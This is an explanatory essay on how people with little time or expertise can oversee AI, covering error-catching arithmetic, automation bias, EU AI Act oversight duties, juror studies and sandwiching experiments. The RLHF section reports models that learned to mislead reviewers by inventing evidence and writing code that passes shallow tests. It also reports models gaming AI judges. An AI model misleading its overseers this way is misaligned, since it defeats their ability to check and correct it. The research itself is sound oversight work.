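# Designing AI oversight for supervisors with little time and shallow expertise

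## The task of a non-expert overseer and how to measure success

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor an AI system and giving them the authority to correct or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. One of their examples is a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of head scans but could have read the scans without it.

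Many people with the authority to accept, reject or stop an AI output or system lack the knowledge to check it unaided. Such a person is a *non-expert overseer*. AI safety researchers work on the same problem under the name *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. As these systems improve, more specialists also become unable to check them unaided.

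### Four overseers

A director sits on the board of an insurer whose management wants AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps) to process claims and deal directly with repair firms' agents. The board has perhaps half an hour to approve the plan, refuse it or attach conditions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for organisations facing this choice. They warn that controls that are sufficient when one company governs every agent do not carry over once outside agents join.

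A juror hears that facial-recognition software matched the defendant to a face on security video. The juror must decide how much weight to give the match but cannot find out how often the software errs on footage of that quality.

In 2026, members of the European Parliament had to vote on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. Its backers cited simplification and competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time. To choose between these views, a legislator needs some idea of what the systems might do during the delay.

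An AI safety reviewer receives a developer's safety report a few days before a model's release. According to the report, the developer's monitoring would catch the model if it tried to sabotage its own tests. The reviewer must endorse that claim, dispute it or ask for a delay. The reviewer may know a lot about AI in general but very little about this monitoring system.

All four lack both time and expertise, which are separate problems. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, distinguished between them when explaining why human oversight of an algorithm like Gmail's spam protection can fail. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that he pointed to overseers with many cases and a tight schedule, and also to the possibility that people are not good at judging which accounts deserve a ban.

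*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) nearly isolates the effect of having little time. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Because they knew the subject and had a sample solution, a few more hours would presumably have solved most of the problem.

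An extra afternoon helps the juror much less. More time helps when an overseer can use it to check something, for example by comparing an AI's summary of a contract with the relevant clause. When the overseer can't make such a check, more time only delays the decision, and the overseer needs outside help, such as a specialist or a test result that a layperson can read.

### The chain an error must pass

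Before anyone stops an AI's error, three things have to happen. The erroneous output has to reach the overseer. The overseer has to notice that something is wrong. Then the overseer has to act, by rejecting the output, halting the system or passing the matter to somebody who can. The chance of catching an error is the product of the three:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{shown}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{noticed})$$

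The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so the product is exact even if the steps are not independent.

Suppose the insurer's agents make 100 wrong decisions in a month. The company routes 40 of them to a claims manager, who notices a problem in 20 and acts on 16. The review therefore catches 16% of the errors (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16), and the other 84 go through. The manager may still think the review is going fairly well, because they notice half of the errors sent to them and act on most of those.

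The product also shows which improvements would help most. It would rise to 0.20 if the manager acted on every problem noticed, to 0.32 if the manager noticed every error shown, and to 0.40 if the manager were shown every error. But the last figure assumes that the manager would still notice half of the errors, and a person with twice as many files has half as much time for each. If showing 80 errors instead of 40 tires the manager and cuts the chance of noticing each one from 0.5 to 0.25, the product is still 0.16.

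Gaube and colleagues divide the same path into more steps. On their account, overseers need the right information, have to detect the relevant cues in it and have to interpret those cues correctly. They then need the ability to intervene and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also count motive among the conditions, and motive alone can keep an overseer from intervening. Some organisations set productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, and a claims manager with such a target may see an error and accept the output anyway.

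Catching 16 errors out of 100 may be excellent or nearly worthless, depending on which 16. A *consequential error* is an AI error whose cost, if accepted, is large compared with the cost of reviewing it. Weighting each error by its cost and subtracting the cost of false alarms gives a better measure of what the review is worth:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \sum_i P_i(\text{caught}) \times \text{cost}_i \;-\; (\text{number of false alarms} \times \text{cost of each})$$

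Here *i* runs over the errors, and a full account would also subtract the reviewers' wages. Suppose 95 of the insurer's errors cost €1,000 each and five cost €100,000 each, and the manager also blocks 30 sound decisions, losing €500 on each. If every error has the same 16% chance of being caught, the review saves about €95,000 on average and loses €15,000 to false alarms, for a net gain of about €80,000. If it instead catches 16 small errors and no large ones, the net gain is €1,000. If it catches only the five large errors, the net gain is €485,000.

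### Hits, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

The *hit rate* is the share of the AI's errors shown to an overseer that the overseer flags. It measures only the middle link of the chain, so the claims manager's hit rate is 50% even though the company stops 16% of the AI's errors. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct AI outputs that the overseer wrongly flags.

Neither number means much alone. Anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by objecting to everything, which is why a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", in the words of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI. The paper's remedy is to put true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that reflexive doubt costs points. It then combines the two rates using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick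 out signals from noise:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

*H* is the hit rate and *FA* is the false alarm rate. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the overseer tells errors from correct outputs. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the overseer requires before objecting.

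An overseer who flags 50% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs has a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a criterion of 0.64. A colleague who flags 74% of the errors and 26% of the correct outputs has about the same sensitivity but a criterion of 0. The colleague catches more errors only by objecting more readily, and is no better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Whether an organisation should prefer more missed errors or more false alarms depends on how much harm each does. If 5% of outputs are wrong, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Counting only the harm from mistakes, an overseer whose evidence points neither way should then object only if a missed error does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm.

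In a small test, an overseer who catches three errors out of three has an apparent hit rate of 100%, which makes *d′* infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives a hit rate of 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

Two ways of presenting AI help can produce the same accuracy but leave people with different thresholds for accepting what the AI tells them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) calls this difference hidden bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the measures to overseers that are themselves AI models. It separates two effects that an accuracy score alone would not distinguish: a longer record of the audited system's work might make flawed recommendations harder to catch, or it might push the overseer towards rejecting sound ones.

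A worse defect of accuracy is that an overseer can score well without checking anything if the AI is usually right. The *deference baseline* is the accuracy an overseer would get by always accepting the AI's answer. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this baseline is 95%. The table compares an overseer who approves everything without reading it with two others over 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. It assumes a loss of 20 units for each missed error and one unit for each false alarm.

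| Overseer | Errors flagged (of 50) | Correct outputs flagged (of 950) | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 1,000 |
| Checks and sometimes objects | 25 | 40 | 93.5% | 540 |
| Flags everything | 50 | 950 | 5.0% | 950 |

The overseer who does the most good can score below the deference baseline, which is the accuracy achieved by always accepting the AI's answer. A manager who ranked staff by accuracy would then promote someone who never checks the AI's work over the more useful overseer.

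Psychologists have studied for decades why people drift towards that first row. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. It causes errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. The resulting behaviour, following the AI when it is wrong, is called *over-reliance*. The opposite fault, *under-reliance*, is rejecting the AI when it is right.

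Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found both faults in ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by people, some of them trained dermatologists, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it correctly contradicted people's first judgment, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. But these wrong contradictions made up only 13% of all cases, while the AI was wrong in 23%. In the remaining 10% or so, the person had apparently made the same mistake as the AI and so saw no reason to object. By this rough arithmetic, people rejected about 45% of the AI's errors.

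The same study shows how a gain in overall accuracy can hide a loss on some cases. Berger and colleagues also simulated an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. Overall accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher than when people received the AI's advice directly, but accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong was about 12 points lower. That is a fair trade if AI errors do little harm, but it could be a terrible one if they have serious consequences.

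*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also splits its results on 122 low-confidence questions by whether the AI was right. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The main measure of success is the overseer's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, alongside the false alarm rate. Surprisingly few studies measure this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on the AI when they should. It excluded several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so the existing evidence is mostly about people without special knowledge.

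The figure is even harder to get in live work, because nobody has a list of the errors that overseers missed. Organisations can plant known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, to check whether overseers notice them. Researchers can run *sandwiching* experiments, in which non-experts supervise a more capable AI, and experts who took no part in the supervision score the result.

### Oversight as a legal duty

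Legislators have begun to require human oversight by law, usually without asking for any of these numbers. The best-known case is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and parts of medicine, and does not set a hit rate. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to keep in mind that people may trust such a system too much or follow it without thinking, which the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing and border control.

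The duty does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the Digital Omnibus delayed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had by then published only one harmonised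 standard, on quality management.

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that "keep a human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States too, in both White House policy and new state laws.

Legislating for awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since a person can know about the bias and still follow the machine. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that regulators can easily enforce the awareness duty. They also argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so does too little about design and working context as causes of the bias. Employers control part of that context, such as how many files a reviewer must clear in a day, and a provider's warning in the manual doesn't change it.

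In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require, and because the policies are written as if they can, having an overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can then adopt a system it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits, and when the system does harm, the blame can fall on the employee who approved the output. Green's cases include police use of facial recognition in London and Detroit, which produces the kind of evidence our juror has to weigh. If Green is right, a useless overseer can be worse than none. Gaube and colleagues favour human oversight but concede this danger, writing of an "illusion of control".

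Defenders of oversight answer that its quality depends partly on design, and that anyone willing to fund a study can test it. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which human operators caught the errors of automated systems, though they acknowledge that training and confidence scores help inconsistently. Results were also inconsistent in the studies that Raees and Papangelis collected. Attempts to improve people's reliance on AI worked in seven, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six.

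*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a possible test in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while testers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. An easier alternative is a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. An organisation could meet every item without its overseers ever stopping an error. Testing overseers, however, requires people trained in experimental methods, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another, or in the same one after a software update.

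Green and these authors disagree less than it first appears, because Green also wants evidence. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts the algorithm. The remaining dispute is about what should happen when nobody has tested the oversight. Green would keep the algorithm out, whereas a checklist reading of Article 14 would allow it with an untested overseer.

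## How non-experts judge claims they cannot check

A juror who cannot test a facial-recognition match may hear specialists testify about it, often one for each side, and then has to decide which one to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) gave this problem the form that many philosophers have since used. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other, and has no opinions on the subject or none firm enough to settle the matter. The novice lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before the decision is due.

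Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes have good reason to believe one expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence that might provide it: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, so applying the list to AI systems is an inference, and some kinds of evidence apply much better than others.

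### Arguments and credentials

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice cannot check it and *exoteric* if the novice can. For our juror, "The camera was four metres up" is exoteric, but the claim that matters, "At this resolution the software is wrong less than 1% of the time", is esoteric. The juror also can't tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, because the two experts will disagree about that too.

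The juror can still watch how the experts respond to each other's points. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the juror may take this as a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

A smooth answer is even weaker evidence of correctness when it comes from a language model, which replies promptly and in good prose whether or not it is right. If the answer survives objections from someone competent, that may still be some evidence for it, although a skilled debater can also mislead a lay judge.

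Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because established authorities certify that a person has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are benchmark scores and reports from outside evaluators. An overseer can probably infer less from these than from a degree. A person who passes a medical exam can usually do many other things that doctors do, but a model's score on the exam is weaker evidence that it can do them too.

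### Agreement between models

Asking a second AI model is cheap, and a director with half an hour may well do it. Goldman's analysis of agreement shows how much the second answer is worth. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the events that the first and second expert endorse it. The novice should multiply the odds on *H* by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

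The first factor on the right measures the weight of the first expert's opinion alone. The second measures what the other expert adds, which depends on how likely that expert is to agree when the first one is wrong. A guru's blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second factor is 1 and the follower adds nothing. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

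Suppose the director asks whether a contract makes the insurer liable for a repair firm's mistakes, and initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. The first model says yes in 80% of the cases where the insurer is liable and in 20% of those where it is not, so a yes raises the probability of liability to 80%. A yes from a second, equally accurate model would raise it to 94% if the two models' errors were independent. But if the second model agrees with 95% of the first model's correct yeses and 80% of its wrong ones, the second yes multiplies the odds by only about 1.19 (0.95/0.80), and the probability rises to 83%.

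Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers, so there is a real risk that they make the same errors. A director who gets the same answer from three chatbots may have learned little more than she would have from one. Someone with a set of questions whose answers are known can measure this overlap by counting how often one model repeats another's mistakes.

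In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about agreement among experts who are not independent is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. But Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, so the objection does not justify the director in counting how many chatbots agree.

### Interests and track records

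An expert's interests are often easier to find out than anything else about them. Goldman cites a finding that people can use without understanding oncology. In a study of published research on new cancer drugs, 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

An AI safety reviewer can apply the same discount for self-interest to a developer's report on its own model. The model's own claims are harder to judge because it has no financial interest, but its training can bias its answers as self-interest would. If training rewards answers that people approve of, the model's answers will lean towards winning approval, and the overseer may be unable to detect this in any single answer.

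Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past claims without sharing the expertise, because a statement can be esoteric (checkable only by experts) at one time and exoteric (checkable by novices) later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get such predictions right repeatedly can infer that the person knows something, without learning any astronomy.

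Goldman admits that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to collect a witness's track record. An AI system's track record is easier to collect than a human expert's, because a tester can give the system thousands of questions with known answers in a day. The tester could try the facial-recognition software on footage as poor as the video in the juror's case, and the juror would understand the result.

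Such a record applies to only one version of a system, and an update can make it obsolete. It also covers only questions that somebody could eventually answer, which may be easier than the ones an overseer needs help with. Deciding whether the old questions resemble the new one can take expertise. The legislator voting on a 16-month delay wants to know what future systems will do, and there are few past cases of that kind to score.

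### What mock jurors go by

In the best-known jury experiment on this question, *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996), 54 mock jurors watched an hour-long video of a civil trial. The plaintiff claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. Each side called one scientist, and the jurors had no track record for either.

The researchers made four versions of the trial, which differed only in the credentials and language of the plaintiff's scientist. In two versions, he had degrees from prestigious universities, had published 45 articles on cancer and edited a journal. In the other two, he came from obscure institutions and had published much less. Within each pair, he described liver disease in rats plainly in one version and used jargon such as "hepatomegalocytosis" in the other. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged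 that the plain and complex versions contained equivalent information. The defence's scientist was always eminent and hard to follow.

| Plaintiff's scientist | Complex: voted for plaintiff | Complex: estimated chance that PCBs caused the illness | Plain: voted for plaintiff | Plain: estimated chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong credentials | 91% | 96% | 64% | 53% |
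| Modest credentials | 64% | 49% | 83% | 70% |

Scientists with stronger credentials won more verdicts only when the testimony was complex. When it was plain, those with weaker credentials appeared to do better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Only 12 to 16 people watched each version, so "91% against 64%" means 11 out of 12 people against 10 out of 16. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.001 for that difference (the chance of a gap at least this large if credentials had no effect), but an exact test on those counts gives about 0.18. Stronger evidence supports the probability estimates and the overall finding that the effect of credentials depended on complexity. The video had no cross-examination, and the jurors did not deliberate.

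The jurors also remembered the testimony well, answering about seven of ten true-or-false questions correctly, with no differences between the versions. So jargon didn't stop them from taking in what the scientist said. If it hampered them, it was presumably in judging whether he was right. An overseer who can repeat every claim in an AI's report but can't test any of them is in the same position.

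Cooper and colleagues found that a scientist with strong credentials was more convincing in jargon than in plain language, which should worry anyone who reads technical reports. They had not predicted this result and could not fully explain it.

Later work looked at other cues. Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *Hired Gun Effect*, ran three experiments on the shortcuts jurors use to judge experts, including one that varied both an expert's fee and credentials. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) review earlier research in *Individual versus group decision making* and report that complex language makes mock jurors less likely to notice flaws in the science and more likely to rely on an expert's pay and how often the expert testifies. Pay is at least relevant on Goldman's account, because it bears on the expert's interests.

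In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak research. All the jurors heard a cross-examination about matters such as credentials, and half also heard one that exposed the flaws in the weaker research. Individually, the jurors who had the flaws pointed out to them were better at siding with the stronger expert.

The main challenge to the credentials finding is *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025), which reports three studies with 1,853 mock jurors, many times the 1996 sample. Participants read about a murder trial in which an expert with either a bachelor's degree or a PhD testified that DNA on the victim's car door came from the defendant. In the first study, the PhD slightly raised ratings of the expert's expertise but had no significant effect on verdicts. How satisfying participants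 found the explanation mattered far more, with each extra point on a seven-point scale associated with almost double the odds of a guilty vote. Across all three studies, satisfaction was the only factor that consistently predicted perceived expertise and, through it, verdicts.

The two findings are compatible because Gittings and colleagues compared academic degrees rather than the prestige of whole careers, and did not vary how hard the testimony was to follow in their first two studies. Participants in the first study also gave their verdict before they rated the explanation, so some may have rated it highly because they had just agreed with it, rather than agreed because they found it convincing. The third study addressed this by varying the expert's confidence, clarity and fluency.

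Feeling satisfied by an explanation is no safer a guide to whether it is correct than an expert's degree. People can tell whether an explanation satisfies them without knowing whether it is correct. A developer can also train a language model to give more satisfying explanations, whereas an expert's degree stays the same from one trial to the next.

### Training on human approval

Developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to train most chatbots. People rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict the ratings, and then they adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. This makes the model more accurate if the raters can check its answers. Otherwise, the raters reward whatever looks right to them, and the model learns to produce answers of that kind.

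*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of RLHF on human reviewers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Few people could have read a whole passage in that time, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The reviewers did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

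The share of answers that reviewers approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, depending on the set-up, although the answers were barely more accurate.

| Task and source of the reward | Reviewers' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
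| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 percentage points |

In the first row, the reviewers' accuracy fell from 59% to 35%, which is worse than a coin toss.

On the reading questions, the trained models misled people by picking out favourable evidence or inventing it, and by making arguments that were consistent but untrue. On the programming tasks, reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It then produced programs that were partly wrong but passed the reviewers' tests. The programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, so reviewers were less likely to catch the errors that remained.

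Nobody had instructed these models to deceive, which also made the problem harder to detect by examining their internal activity. A technique that does this had been almost perfect at detecting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

The study used models with seven billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. It also kept the time limit fixed within each task, so it cannot show how much better the reviewers would have done with an hour.

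Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found the same pattern with newer training methods and AI judges instead of people. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them whenever a judge that had not seen the correct solution accepted their answer. With one mid-sized judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. When Wang instead rewarded the larger model for correct answers, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the training method could improve that model's accuracy.

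Better judges were less affected. With the strongest judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy held steady. If people are like these judges, an overseer's skill limits how much a model can gain by being convincing. That assumption is very uncertain, because Wang's judges were small language models. The experiment shows that the pressure identified in 2024 also arises in newer set-ups, but it doesn't measure how often today's strongest systems mislead a person who has only ten minutes.

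### Judging against the clock

Persuasive errors and short deadlines should make a bad combination. Experiments that vary the time people have with AI advice partly bear this out.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had members of the public prescribe medicine to sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Two on-screen timers created time pressure, one with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per case.

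In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When they saw the AI's advice from the start, the timers cut their average time per case from 48 seconds to 39. They followed faulty advice (the wrong and second-best recommendations together) 56% of the time with timers and 51% without, a difference that could easily be chance. However, people who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was removed, so the blocks without timers were not really free of time pressure.

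The second experiment fixed this by assigning each of its 316 participants to only one condition. This time the timers significantly increased over-reliance among people who saw the AI's advice from the start. Under time pressure, these people were also faster and more over-reliant than those who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Average accuracy did not differ detectably between the two groups. An organisation that tracked only speed and accuracy would therefore have preferred to show the advice from the start, even though people then followed more of the AI's errors.

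Specialists also sometimes follow wrong AI advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the assisted judgments an expert abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one.

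The time limit left that 7% unchanged, but the experts gave the advice more weight. Researchers measure this weight on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). An expert who first says 40%, hears 60% from the AI and settles on 52% scores 0.6. According to an earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), the average weight in the cases where experts gave up a correct estimate was 0.58 without a time limit and 0.65 with one. Their final estimates in those cases were also further from the truth with the time limit. There were few such cases, so this only hints that time pressure makes accepted errors worse rather than more frequent. In the net-benefit formula, that would increase the harm from each error without changing the chance of catching it.

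Earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on it more and another in which they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment in which the direction of the effect depended on the type of task and on when in the decision the pressure began. One plausible reason is that considering advice also takes time. A hurried person may accept an answer that is already on the screen but skip advice that arrives after they have made up their mind.

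The benefits of advice also depend on who receives it. In an exploratory analysis of their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues divided people by how often they followed faulty advice. Only those who followed it less often were more accurate with AI help than either people alone or the AI alone. The tendency to follow faulty advice was fairly stable, since behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted behaviour in the next ten. Among the pathologists, those with more experience and more confidence in their unaided judgments relied less on the AI. That experiment tested only 28 specialists, so it does not show whether non-experts would do worse under the same conditions, though that is a reasonable expectation.

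Judges, by contrast, often override software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear, according to a review of research on criminal courts, mostly American (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026, *Man and Machine*). The review found that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Some of that may be under-reliance, but judges also have reasons to disagree with the tools. Most of the tools are fairly simple statistical formulas. Given one defendant who later reoffends or misses court and one who does not, a typical pretrial tool gives the first a higher risk score about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge can also observe information that the software lacks, such as a defendant's remorse, along with misleading cues such as demeanour. There is little evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

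## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts questioning a more knowledgeable AI

Researchers usually can't tell whether judges are right to override a risk score, because nobody knows how the other decision would have turned out. Sandwiching experiments avoid this problem by having outside experts score how well the non-experts supervised the AI.

### Three roles and two loops

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only good medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. The model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on a great deal of outdated and mistaken writing, and its answer to a question about symptoms may draw on either.

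The non-experts in such an experiment understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack knowledge needed to do it or check it. The model has most of that knowledge but doesn't reliably use it when simply asked. The experts could do the task well themselves, but they don't take part until the end.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes sandwiching as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, which here means getting it to use what it knows for the task they set. They might question it in a particular way or retrain it on their feedback, checking the results and trying again until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts then review its behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use the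 experts' assessment to revise the method, and the non-experts repeat the inner loop. The researchers stop when they can say whether any method of this kind works and, if not, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

The inner loop ends when the non-experts are convinced, which may happen too early. In ordinary oversight nobody would notice this, but in a sandwiching experiment the experts do. The long-term aim is a method that works on the first attempt without expert confirmation, which may not be available to people supervising more capable systems.

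The model's ability has to lie between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. If the non-experts knew more than the model, they could check its answers unaided, and we would learn little from the experiment about overseers who can't. If the model knew more than the experts, nobody could score the result.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first sandwiching experiment in a simplified form. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts.

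The experiments used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialised knowledge, so it tests people who lack that knowledge. QuALITY tests people who lack time, because its questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five.

Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The model received a question only if the participant typed it in, though in the reading task it had the story. Participants could press a reset button to clear the conversation and ask again without the model's earlier answer influencing the new one. After choosing an option and stating their confidence, participants saw the correct answer.

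| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the deference baseline by about 18 percentage points on both sets. They still beat it by about 10 points when the baseline used the model at its best, writing out its reasoning 20 times and keeping the version that a scoring model rated highest.

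Participants answering the exam questions learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and background first, so that they could think about the question before hearing an answer that might be wrong. Others asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. In the reading task, the most useful request was for a quotation that contained the answer, because participants could search the story for it. The exam questions had no source text that participants could check in this way.

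Accuracy and confidence both rose, but the confidence was not always justified. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the four people's combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scoring allowed. Those 84 answers included about 16 of the 22 wrong ones. In the reading task, about 11 of the 14 wrong answers had maximum confidence. An organisation that sent a specialist only the answers below maximum confidence would have missed roughly three-quarters of the errors.

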